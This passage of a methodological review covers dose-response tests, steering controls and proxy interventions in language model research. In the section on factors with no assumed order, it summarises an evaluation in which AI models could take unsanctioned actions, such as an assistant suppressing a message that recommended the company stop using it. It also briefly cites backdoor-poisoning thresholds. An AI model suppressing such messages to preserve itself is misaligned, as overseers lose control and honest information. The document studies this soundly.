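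Cacioli trained 45 models, using five seeds for each combination of three model sizes and three lengths of training. Each of these nine combinations gave 25 series of four doses, one for each of five noun pairs with each of the five seeds. To test for a trend, Cacioli used Kendall's tau, which is closely related to the Jonckheere-Terpstra count but runs from −1 (always falling) to +1 (always rising). Tau was between 0.24 and 0.50 in all nine combinations, and every p-value was below 0.002.

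Before training the models, Cacioli also registered a stricter criterion: more than half of the series in every cell had to rise at every step. Eight of the nine cells met it. In the ninth, which contained the largest models with the longest training, only 12 of the 25 series rose at every step.

Missing this criterion is not evidence against a trend. Four values in random order rise at every step with a probability of 1/24, so chance would produce about one such series in 25. The average slope in the ninth cell was nearly twice as steep as in the cell with the smallest and least trained models, where all 25 series rose at every step. Cacioli suggests that the better models had learned that adults eventually change the subject, so each further repetition added less. Smaller increases are still increases, so this can explain the reversals only if later repetitions had no effect or a negative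 one in some series. Cacioli did find most of the reversals at the second and third repetitions.

The p-values for tau are harder to interpret. They match a calculation that treats all 100 values in a cell as independent, although these came from only five models. Treating them as independent could make the p-values too small, because values from the same model share a seed, or too large, because differences between series count as noise even though every series contains all four doses. For a separate hypothesis, Cacioli used the five models as the units, and the p-value was 0.031 in every cell. This is 1/32, the smallest value such a test can produce with five models, which occurs when all five agree.

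### Detection as a function of the assigned dose

Researchers can also use a statistical model that assumes a monotonic response. Ferrara (2026) designed one in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to study whether language models can detect alterations to their activations. The dose is the strength of the alteration and the response is whether the language model reports a change. Sham runs, in which Ferrara altered nothing, provide the comparison.

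A strong alteration can garble a model's output, and the model may then report a change because its own text looks odd. Analysing only the runs in which the output barely changed does not safely solve this problem, because the damage is an effect of the alteration, and selecting runs by such an effect can create a false trend across doses.

Suppose half of the prompts are robust and half are fragile. Whatever the dose, the model reports a change on 60% of the robust prompts and 20% of the fragile ones. A low dose damages no outputs, while a high dose damages the outputs for all the fragile prompts. Among the runs with undamaged outputs, the model reports a change 40% of the time at the low dose and 60% of the time at the high dose. Reports seem to increase with the dose, although the dose didn't affect whether the model reported a change on any prompt.

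Ferrara therefore models detection as a function of the dose that the experimenter assigned:

logit P(y = 1) = β₀ + β₁z + z·g(δ) + b.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and y = 1 means that the language model reports a change. z is 1 for an altered run and 0 for a sham, and δ is the dose. g is a flexible curve that starts at zero and never decreases, while b accounts for differences between test items, places in the network and language models. β₁ represents the detection that remains as the dose approaches zero, where damage to the output also disappears.

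Estimating β₁ means extrapolating below the lowest dose tested. An alteration of zero strength is identical to a sham, so if detection depends smoothly on strength, it must disappear as strength approaches zero. A positive β₁ would therefore suggest that models can detect alterations weaker than any in the experiment, and the estimate could change if the researchers added lower doses. Ferrara acknowledges that the range of doses is the researcher's choice.

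The design also includes only runs in which the altered component influenced the answer to the original task. Researchers can determine this only after intervening, and the design is meant to avoid restrictions of this kind. Ferrara treats the restriction as defining a subgroup, not as a causal adjustment.

Ferrara has not published estimates from this model, partly because there was almost no detection to explain. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from two language models, the rate at which the models reported a change differed by only 0.14 percentage points. The confidence interval for detection excluded zero because the sample was so large, but the sign of the effect depended on how unreadable answers were scored. The main analysis dropped pairs with an unreadable answer and found a tiny positive effect. When Ferrara kept those answers and counted them as reporting no change,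 the effect became negative and about thirty times larger.

Dropping unreadable answers also selects the data by something the intervention affects. In another set of measurements, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% in sham runs. Excluding incoherent answers, as Dubiński and colleagues did, carries the same risk.

### Factors with no assumed order

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assumed no order. They built 11 simulated environments in which a model could act against human intentions. In one, an AI assistant that chose messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company stop using the AI. The researchers varied 12 factors at random and independently of one another, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

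Some of the factors had only two values, such as whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of the humans. Others formed a scale. One set of instructions had five levels, from requiring the model to consult humans to strongly encouraging it to act independently. The statistical model was

log odds of an unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a baseline that can differ for each model and environment, and c_i has a separate value for every level of factor F_i. A reversal between two levels of independence could therefore show up in the estimates, whereas Ferrara's curve would have smoothed it away. The disadvantage is that five separate values are harder to estimate precisely than one slope. The analysis was Bayesian, so it started with a broad range of plausible values for each effect and narrowed the range using the data.

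The most influential factors included giving the AI an explicit goal and creating a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effect of each at roughly a factor of 1.5. This factor applies to the odds, so it raises a rate of 2% to about 3%, but a rate of 50% only to 60%.

The large number of samples makes these results look more certain than they are, just as 200 answers from one run do. The 11 environments were variations on only six scenarios, and goal conflict might have a different effect in a seventh. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each model equal weight and reduced the weight of environments that shared a scenario. They note that a better analysis would treat a model's sensitivity in each environment as one draw from a distribution, so that even a large sample from one environment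 would count as a single data point. They didn't use it because it would have needed many more environments.

They also had to deal with circular analysis, in which researchers use the same kind of result to design a test and to draw conclusions from it. The models typically never misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers revised them until some did. Suppose they had made all these revisions with a threat to the AI present, and then removed the threat. Misbehaviour would probably have fallen through regression to the mean even if the threat had no effect, because they would have kept the revisions that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat present.

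To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This only partly worked because the combinations were not equally likely. Goal conflict was present in 75% of them, for example, so the researchers mostly learned which revisions worked when there was a conflict. Any remaining bias would exaggerate the effect of conflict. The researchers acknowledge this but don't consider it a major limitation.

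A dose-response test can show a false trend if researchers rewrite the questions until the model trained at the highest dose gives bad answers. Models trained at lower doses will then tend to look safer, even if the dose has no effect. Researchers can avoid this by developing the questions on models from every dose and then measuring the response in newly trained models.

### Choosing the number and spacing of doses

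For a fixed number of runs, using only the lowest and highest doses is the most efficient way to detect a straight-line trend. The estimated slope becomes more precise as the sum of the dose scores' squared distances from their average increases. With fifteen runs spread equally over the scores 0 to 4, this sum is 30. With seven runs at one end and eight at the other, it is about 60, which makes z about 1.4 times as large. But without intermediate doses, the test can't reveal a threshold, a plateau or a reversal.

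A compromise is to train 4, 2, 3, 2 and 4 models at the five doses. The sum is then 36, so z is about 10% larger than with three models at each dose, and researchers can still estimate how much runs vary at every dose because each has at least two. The number of doses needed depends on which shapes the researchers want to distinguish. Detecting a reversal requires at least three doses. Checking whether an Emax curve fits requires at least five, because the curve has four parameters and can usually pass almost exactly through four rising points.

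The doses should be closest together where the curve might bend. For incorrect training data, Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment at shares between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject, so evenly spaced percentages are reasonable. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found the threshold between 100 and 250 documents. Five evenly spaced doses from 0 to 10,000 documents would put every dose except zero above that threshold. Doubling the dose each time, from 60 to 120, 240 and 480, would locate the threshold more precisely. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers who score doses on a logarithmic scale for the Cochran-Armitage test have to decide in advance what score to give it.

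When nobody knows where the bend is, a few pilot runs at widely spaced doses can help find it. The main test should then use new runs, because the researchers chose its doses based on the pilot results. The pilot can also help them decide how many runs they need. If the correlation within a run is 0.03 and the true slope is as steep as in the worked example, three runs at each of the five doses give about an 80% chance of a significant trend. A higher correlation would require more runs, so it is worth training several of the pilot models at the same dose to estimate the correlation.

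## Separating a specific effect from general damage to the model

A trend test can show that a response rises with the dose, but not why. In steering experiments, the cause may be general damage, which always grows with the dose. A strong enough push in any direction damages the model's output, and damaged output can look like the behaviour the researchers were trying to produce.

Suppose researchers think they have found the direction that represents Paris, and steer against it to stop a model from mentioning the city. As they increase the strength, the model mentions Paris less and less, until it never does. But if the model is just repeating a single word by then, it never mentions Rome either. Steering against a meaningless direction could have produced much the same monotonic decline to zero.

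### Why any strong push damages the output

Steering changes an activation h into h + αv. While αv is small compared with h, the sum depends mostly on h, and so on the prompt. Once αv is much larger than h, the sum is nearly the same for every prompt. Most language models normalise activations before each layer uses them, which keeps their direction but discards their overall length. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a theoretical result that, because of this normalisation, a model's raw output scores approach the same limit for every prompt as the steering strength α grows.

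Pinto also cites a result from a simplified model, in which the increase in prediction error on training text is roughly proportional to α² when the steering strength α is small. Halving the strength therefore cuts this kind of damage to about a quarter, while an effect proportional to α only halves. Weak steering thus gives the best ratio of effect to damage, provided that the behaviour responds to it at all.

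Pinto also shows how damage can distort a fitted curve. Pinto compared the strength that produces half the effect (the ED50 of the Emax curve) when a model is chatting and when it is using tools as an agent. For OLMo-2-7B, the response in the agent setting was 0.995 at a strength of 30 and about zero at 43, while the share of coherent outputs fell from 23% to 1%. This collapse made the fitted curve slope downwards and put its midpoint at 37.1. The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fit implied that the model needs more than twice the strength as an agent. In the raw data, the agent curve crossed the halfway mark at a *lower* strength than the chat curve. Pinto excluded this case, although it would have been the largest shift towards agents needing more strength.

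### Random directions of equal length

A random direction is the steering equivalent of placebo training data. At every strength, researchers add a random vector as long as the steering vector and measure the same response. If R_v(α) is the response to the chosen direction and R_rand(α) the average response to random ones, the specific effect is

S(α) = R_v(α) − R_rand(α).

If damage alone explains the response, both curves rise together and S(α) stays near zero.

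One random direction is not enough as a control, because random directions differ in their effects. If the chosen direction were no different from K random ones, it would still have a 1/(K + 1) chance of having the largest effect. That chance is 17% with five random directions and 9% with ten. Researchers need 19 to reduce it to 5%, unless they also use the size of the gap between the chosen direction's effect and the random ones' effects.

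However, vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer towards various directions and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. On one measure of the change in output, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. Directions that represented a concept, such as gender or wealth, tended to have more effect than random ones. A random vector may therefore do less damage than a steering vector of the same length, and part of that difference would then be mistaken for a specific effect.

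Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used a stricter control. They built their concept directions by averaging the differences in activations between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the control, they did the same with 30 randomly paired prompts that had no concept in common. The model's activations do vary along the resulting "random-difference" direction, but it shouldn't represent any particular concept.

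The choice of random control can change a conclusion. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a dispute about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components and rebuild them imperfectly. Replacing an activation with its rebuilt version changed a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original, which suggested that the rebuilding errors were unusually harmful. But compared with more realistic baselines, the errors did not have an abnormally large effect.

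Researchers could also match the arms on damage instead of length. They would increase the strength of the random directions until the text became as incoherent as it was under the steering vector, then compare the behaviour.

### Reversing the sign

If a direction represents formality, adding it should make a model's text more formal and subtracting it should make it less formal. Damage has no reason to respect the sign. Researchers can use this to split a response in two:

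- targeted part = [R(α) − R(−α)] / 2
- common part = [R(α) + R(−α)] / 2 − R(0)

Suppose a judge rates 20% of a model's answers as formal without steering, 50% at +α and 30% at −α. The targeted part of the effect is half the difference between the two steered rates, or 10 percentage points. The common part is their average increase over the unsteered rate, or 20 points. Researchers who compared only +α with no steering would have attributed all 30 points to the targeted effect.

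The common part can have causes other than damage. If none of the answers had been formal without steering, subtracting the direction could not have lowered the rate, and even a perfectly specific effect would have looked half common. Some behaviours are also easier to push one way than the other. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) found it easier to steer prose from calm to storm than back.

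### Coherence and unrelated abilities at every strength

*Typhoon* scored control and coherence separately at eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the typical length of an activation. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence declined at the higher strengths. Settings chosen by the control score alone would therefore have made the text less coherent.

An average over all trials can't show whether traits appear before the damage or along with it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when researchers requested the same traits in a prompt. Relevance to the topic was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. Steering therefore did a lot of damage overall, but determining when the traits appeared would require scores for both the traits and the damage at each steering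 strength.

Unrelated abilities provide a further check. The blogger bamdad, in *Same recipe, different curves*, steered three models with formality directions and gave them two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. At a strength of 4.4% of the activation's length, the first model in the table below lost nothing on MMLU and 7 points on GSM8K, and the other two hardly changed. These are the scores without steering and at 28.4%:

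| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, strong steering | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, strong steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 36% | 56% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 53% | 38% | 33% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen's score of zero suggests that it had stopped producing readable answers, which is a much more general failure than forgetting facts.

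The same experiments produced a large false effect. Steering in an early layer of Mistral appeared to raise formality by 15.6, even though the formality score, which was based on word choice, nominally ran from 0 to 5. The steered text was degenerate and repetitive, and bamdad rejected the result.

Researchers can sort all the answers at each strength into three groups: coherent answers that show the behaviour, coherent answers that don't, and incoherent answers. A specific effect moves answers from the second group to the first, while general damage increases the third. Dropping the incoherent answers would select data by something the dose affects, which Ferrara's design was meant to avoid.

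### A window between control and collapse

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tried to predict when an intervention changes a behaviour without wrecking the output. The interventions were very small ones. A single neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Liu added a chosen amount of this vector, t, to the existing activation r:

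r(t) = r + tv.

To make doses comparable across neurons and models, Liu defined a budget, B = ‖r‖/‖v‖, the dose at which the added vector is as long as the existing activation. In units of this budget, a dose t is g = t/B.

For most neurons, v starts out almost perpendicular to r. The two then form the short sides of a right triangle, with lengths ‖r‖ and g‖r‖, and the new activation is the long side, with length ‖r‖√(1 + g²). The alignment of the new activation with v, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore

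g‖r‖ / (‖r‖√(1 + g²)) = g/√(1 + g²).

| Dose g | Alignment with v |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.97 |

Measurements on six model architectures matched the formula to two decimal places, which suggests the set-up was sound. But the formula follows from geometry alone and applies to any perpendicular vector, whatever its effect on behaviour.

Liu marked two points on the alignment scale, a trigger at which the behaviour flips and a ceiling at which the output collapses. Coherent control exists only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu admits that this is close to a definition. The claim becomes testable only if somebody can work out both points before intervening.

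One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that affects arithmetic. Given problems of the form "a + b =", the model added the numbers until the alignment reached about 0.3, then switched to multiplying them. The ceiling was near 0.84. These alignments correspond to doses of g = 0.31 and g = 1.55, so the usable doses cover a fivefold range. A researcher who tried only g = 0.2 would have concluded that the neuron doesn't control the operation, and one who tried only g = 2 would have concluded that it just breaks the model.

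The correct product of two numbers is a good response to measure, because garbled text is very unlikely to contain it. The language of the output is a weaker measure. Liu found a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switched the output from English to Chinese, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. At the ceiling, the text was still Chinese but had collapsed into repetition, so a language detector alone would have counted it as a success.

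Liu compared each of these two neurons with ten random neurons from the same layer that had similar budgets. The chosen neurons changed the behaviour in every case at their best doses, and none of the twenty random ones ever did. The random neurons left the model writing fluent English or adding correctly, so general damage can't explain the switches. (With ten neurons per layer, the confidence interval still allows up to 28% of a layer's neurons to have the same power.)

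At higher doses, random neurons also collapse the output. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of several models. In five Qwen and Llama models, the output collapsed at an average dose between 1.37 and 1.65 budgets. In Gemma-3 it collapsed at 0.31, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.30 and leaves almost no usable dose range for a behaviour with a trigger of 0.3. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on the model, and only the trigger is specific to the neuron and behaviour.

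The measured threshold also depends on how much of the output researchers read. At an alignment of 0.28, Qwen switched to Chinese at the first token, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens to switch. Researchers who read only the first few tokens will overestimate the threshold.

To predict whether each of fifteen new neurons would have a window, Liu estimated their ceilings from the model's parameters and one pass over generic text, and their triggers from the type of behaviour. These neurons affected refusal, not language or arithmetic. The predictions were right for 11 of the 15. Ten of the neurons had a window, so predicting a window every time would have been right for 10. One more correct prediction is no evidence that the method can tell which neurons will work.

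The estimated ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, which Liu treats as the main result. This is less accurate than it sounds, because the alignment curve is nearly flat around a ceiling of 0.84. An error of 0.14 in either direction there means that the output could collapse anywhere between about 1 and 5 budgets. The error was about half as large in the first 80% of the layers.

### Thresholds and plateaus as evidence of a mechanism

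The Mechanistic Validity project, which publishes standards for claims about model internals, treats the shape of the dose-response curve as evidence. To pass its *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, an effect must rise monotonically with the strength of the intervention and have a visible threshold and plateau. Researchers must test at least seven strengths and compare the target task with unrelated tasks at each one.

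The argument for treating a plateau as evidence of a specific effect is that a specific mechanism has a limited effect. Once the intervention has saturated the mechanism, more strength adds nothing, whereas general disruption keeps making everything worse. A curve that only rises is compatible with both. The argument for treating a threshold as evidence is that a real mechanism has one, unlike random noise.

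The alignment curve undermines the argument about plateaus. Increasing the push from 0 to 1 budget adds 0.71 to the alignment, from 1 to 2 adds 0.18, and from 2 to 4 adds only 0.08. Any response that follows the alignment will therefore level off. This includes the damage from a meaningless direction, as long as that direction is perpendicular to the model's state, as nearly every random direction is in a space with thousands of dimensions. Measures of damage can also level off because they reach their minimum. Qwen's test scores had already fallen to zero, so no further push could have lowered them.

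Whether a plateau appears can depend on the units. The criterion recommends multipliers from 0 to 20. If the budget is 2, that sweep reaches g = 10, and most of the curve is flat. If the budget is 200, it stops at g = 0.1, where the curve is almost perfectly straight. The same mechanism would therefore pass the criterion in one model and fail it in the other.

Changing a model's activations along a random direction also has little effect below a threshold. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), trained models have large regions of activation space in which small changes barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are generally robust to small changes, but less so to changes along concept directions, so a long flat start to a dose-response curve is, if anything, more typical of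 a direction that doesn't represent a concept.

The requirement to measure unrelated tasks at every strength is much more useful, because it shows whether the target behaviour changes before other tasks get worse. If the target behaviour has fully changed while everything else still works, general damage is a poor explanation, as with the neuron that switched addition to multiplication. But the criterion is inconsistent about this order. Under the criterion, unrelated tasks should get worse "beyond the plateau" and also before the target task reaches its plateau. One would expect early losses on unrelated tasks if the intervention were simply damaging the model.

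### Active, inactive and shuffled components

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) tested only five doses but ran two control arms at each. They had trained 256 directions, which they call atoms, to capture changes in a sentence's meaning and ignore changes in its wording. For example, "Describe the conservation of dolphins" and "Describe the conservation of whales" produce different activations, and a weighted sum of up to 32 atoms approximates the difference.

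The dose was the number of atoms, m, that they subtracted from the activation for the second sentence, starting with the largest contributions. If the atoms carry the difference in meaning, the model's predictions should move towards those for the first sentence. The response was

R = 1 − D(after)/D(before),

where D is the divergence between the model's predictions and the target predictions. R is 0 if there is no progress, 1 if the predictions match the target and negative if they move away from it.

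In the inactive arm, they subtracted atoms that played no part in the difference, scaled so that the total push was equally long. In the shuffled arm, they used the right atoms but mixed up the weights and flipped signs. These are the median values of R for the models with the largest and smallest effects at the top dose:

| Model and arm | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 | m = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
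| DeepSeek, active | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.290 |
| DeepSeek, inactive | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek, shuffled | −0.033 | 0.003 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| GLM, active | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| GLM, inactive | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| GLM, shuffled | −0.005 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.005 |

In all seven models tested, the active arm rose at every step, while both controls stayed within 0.013 of zero at the top dose. So neither a push of equal length nor the right atoms with the wrong weights is enough to produce the effect.

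The first column happens to test the effect of sign. With only one atom, there are no weights to mix up, so the shuffled arm can presumably differ from the active arm only in its sign. DeepSeek's values are 0.031 and −0.033, and four of the other models also have pairs of values that are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, which general damage would not produce.

These controls are stronger evidence against general damage than for anything special about the atoms. Subtracting more atoms brings one sentence's activation closer to the other's, so the predictions should move closer too, whatever set of directions is used to describe the difference. In DeepSeek, principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, described the differences almost as accurately as the atoms did (relative error 0.698 versus 0.691). A fourth arm that subtracted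 principal components would have tested whether the atoms are special. Ahtesham and Zhong used principal components as a baseline for the geometry but not in this causal test.

The medians also hide some extreme cases. For Falcon, the median at the top dose was 0.169, but the mean was negative, so a few pairs of sentences must have moved far away from the target. Ahtesham and Zhong attribute this to dividing by very small values of D(before), but general damage to the model could produce the same result in those few pairs.

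### Ten random directions in the magnitude study

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used random directions to find which layers of a model matter for comparing quantities. Cacioli pushed activations at four strengths along a direction meant to represent the size of a number, did the same with ten random directions, and measured how much the probabilities of the model's answers changed. The questions asked which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight".

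| Model and layer | Average change, magnitude direction | Ratio to random directions | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 | Monotonic |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 | Flat |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 | Monotonic |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 | Flat |

Cacioli's results table gives 0.001 for Llama's layer 23, while the discussion gives 0.011, with 0.009 for the random directions. The second pair reproduces the ratio of 1.22, so 0.011 is probably right. If so, without the random directions, the change at layer 23 would have looked like a smaller version of the effect at layer 5, at about 40% of its size. Subtracting the change for the random directions leaves 0.021 at layer 5 and only 0.002 at layer 23. This comparison is essential because the changes are absolute values, which average above zero even if they are pure noise.

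A high ratio isn't sufficient either. Mistral's layer 22 had a ratio of 2.29, but the change was only 0.001 and the curve was flat. Ratios of such small numbers are unstable.

The evidence for layer 5 is suggestive at best. Cacioli's preregistered causal test failed in both models, perhaps because it asked them to compare plain numbers, which they already did almost perfectly. The analysis in the table was exploratory. The direction itself is also doubtful, as Cacioli acknowledges. It came from a regression that predicted the sizes of just 26 numbers from 4,096 activation values, and that many inputs can fit any 26 points perfectly. Cacioli did check that the main axis of variation among the 26 activations correlated with magnitude. A further control would be to shuffle the sizes among the numbers, fit the same regression and steer with the resulting direction. The regression would fit just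 as perfectly using the same activations, but its direction would have nothing to do with magnitude.

### When a flat curve comes from a bad direction

A flat curve at layer 23 could mean that the layer plays no part in comparing quantities, or that the researcher pushed in the wrong direction. The second explanation is very likely for one result in bamdad's formality experiments. Steering Mistral towards formality had no effect, possibly because the unsteered text already scored 4.83 on the nominal five-point scale. But steering away from formality barely changed the score either, though it had plenty of room to fall. Together, these results seemed to show that Mistral resists formality steering.

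To check the direction, bamdad extracted it several times from different subsets of the contrasting examples and measured the cosine similarity between the results. This is near 1 when two extractions find the same direction, near 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. For formality in Mistral, the similarities were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the direction sometimes nearly reversed from one extraction to the next. For sentiment in the same model, using the same share of the examples, the similarity was 0.95, and steering with that direction worked. The flat formality curve therefore reflects the unreliable extraction and is almost no evidence about Mistral itself.

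Too few examples may have been part of the problem. The Mistral figures come from subsets with 70% of the 69 pairs. In Qwen, the formality direction had a similarity of 0.64 with 70% of the pairs and 0.97 with 90%. In bamdad's view, more data can't fix a direction that reverses, but the post gives no figure for Mistral with 90% of the pairs. The post also covers only one direction for each combination of model and concept.

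The bad direction also makes the comparison of test scores harder to interpret. Under strong steering, Mistral lost only 5 points on each test, while Qwen lost all its points. Mistral may be sturdier, or a push along a meaningless direction may do less damage than an equally long push along a meaningful one. Steering Qwen with random directions of the same length would help decide between these explanations.

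## Whether the intervention changes the cause named in the claim

A dose-response test gives evidence about the variable researchers change. They often want a conclusion about another variable that is harder to change, such as the amount of some kind of training. The variable they change is then a proxy, and its dose-response curve supports their conclusion only if the proxy affects the behaviour in the same way as the cause named in the claim. A steering direction can therefore be reliable and outperform every random control, but still be evidence for a different claim from the one researchers want to make.

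A dose-response test could check the claim that safety training makes language models deny being conscious. Safety training here is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful statements. The claim is about what models say, so researchers can test it whether or not any model is conscious. The dose is the amount of safety training, and the response is how often the model denies being conscious.

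Four recent studies bear on this claim. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) surveyed 115 existing models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered features related to deception. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed one direction from models' activations or added another. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) put the same questions to a model at successive stages of its training.

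| Study | What differed | Levels | Amount of safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeTure | The model | 115 existing models | Unknown |
| Berg and colleagues | Strength of deception features | −0.6 to +0.6 | Fixed |
| Kim and colleagues | Safety direction removed, or consciousness direction added | One setting of each per model | Fixed |
| Šekrst | Training stage | Base model and three later stages | Changed along with everything else in the stage |

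None of them varied the amount of safety training while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Comparing finished models and training stages

DeTure analysed about 40 conversations with each model. The model first said which creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, then responded to it, and finally described and rated what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the conversations and, in the final survey, denied having experiences in 18.0%. The rates varied widely between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made each denial in 82–95% of cases, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever made either. DeTure concludes that denial is a policy companies train into their models.

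That is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure training. It uses frequent denial as the sign that a company trained its model to deny, so it can't test whether such training causes denial. A model that had a lot of denial training but rarely denied would look like one that had little. DeTure acknowledges that models with less denial training may also differ in capabilities and in how they follow instructions, and leaves fine-tuning experiments to future work.

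The correlations within the survey are also hard to interpret. In conversations where a model denied having preferences at the start, it later denied having experiences 52–63% of the time, compared with 10–16% in other conversations. But each model contributed about 40 conversations, so this gap may mostly reflect differences between models that nearly always deny and models that rarely do. Models also denied less often after choosing a prompt about consciousness. DeTure calls such prompts "protective" but thinks a common cause is a simpler explanation, and suggests assigning the prompts at random.

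Following one model through its training avoids the differences between companies. Šekrst did this with the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, because its developers had published the intermediate models and much of the data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a web collection that approximates OLMo's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. The standard wording of the denials therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning.

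The answers changed at different stages. Šekrst asked ten questions, most of them about an inner life, and sorted the answers by matching words and phrases:

| Stage | Asserts, plain question | Denies, plain question | Denies after being told it has no inner life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30.0% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2% | 44.0% | 96.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 12.4% | 61.2% | 92.0% |
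| Released model | 8.0% | 58.8% | 92.0% |

Any continuation containing the word "no" could count as a denial, so the base model's 41.2% is not a real rate of denial. Šekrst warns against interpreting the base model's absolute rates for this reason.

The stages also differed in format. The base model received plain text, while the later models received the chat format, which marks whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the released model plain text too, it asserted in 32.4% of its answers to the plain questions, about as often as the base model. So post-training had reduced the assertions only in the chat format, much as insecure code produced misalignment mainly under prompts that resembled code.

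Under another prompt, the later stages had the opposite effect. Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious. The model said it was conscious in 3 of 25 answers after supervised fine-tuning, and in 19 of 25 after the remaining stages. So even in this one model, more training doesn't produce more denial for every question. Each stage also contains many kinds of examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety examples from that of the others.

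### When removing a direction can stand in for less training

Let s be the amount of safety training. Training changes the strength z of some internal direction, and it also changes other things about the model, w. If f(z, w) is the rate of denial, the effect of going from no safety training (0) to the full amount (1) is

f(z₁, w₁) − f(z₀, w₀).

Removing the direction from the fully trained model measures something else:

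f(z₁, w₁) − f(0, w₁).

The two differences are equal only if f(0, w₁) = f(z₀, w₀). In words, a trained model without the direction has to deny being conscious exactly as often as a model that never had the safety training. These invented rates of denial show what can happen otherwise:

| Case | No safety training | Safety training | Safety training, direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy works | 30% | 90% | 30% |
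| The proxy underestimates the effect | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Safety training has no effect | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The last case could arise if the model learned to deny consciousness from ordinary example dialogues. Denials and refusals have similar wording, so removing a direction involved in refusals might disrupt both. Researchers could weaken that direction in ten steps and get a smooth dose-response curve even though safety training had no effect on denial.

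Kim and colleagues rely on the proxy. They removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three small models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2, and treated the result as a simulation of the model without safety training. Separately, they added a direction that distinguishes text affirming consciousness from text denying it. The models then rated from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, and 500 people in the United States had answered the same questions about most of them:

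| Rated | Unmodified models | Safety direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

Both interventions also increased belief in God and the supernatural. Removing the safety direction did not significantly change scores on tests of general knowledge or of reasoning about other people's thoughts, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The results are good evidence that the safety direction influences how these models rate minds, including their own. They do not establish that less safety training would have had the same effect, because the study did not measure f(z₀, w₀).

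In their one comparison across training, Kim and colleagues measured the angles between directions in Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, which is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The average angle between the safety and consciousness directions widened from 94° to 100°, so the two became somewhat more opposed. The angle between the safety direction and one for attributing minds to other things widened from 100° to 110°. A placebo built from questions about physical properties, such as durability, showed no significant shift.

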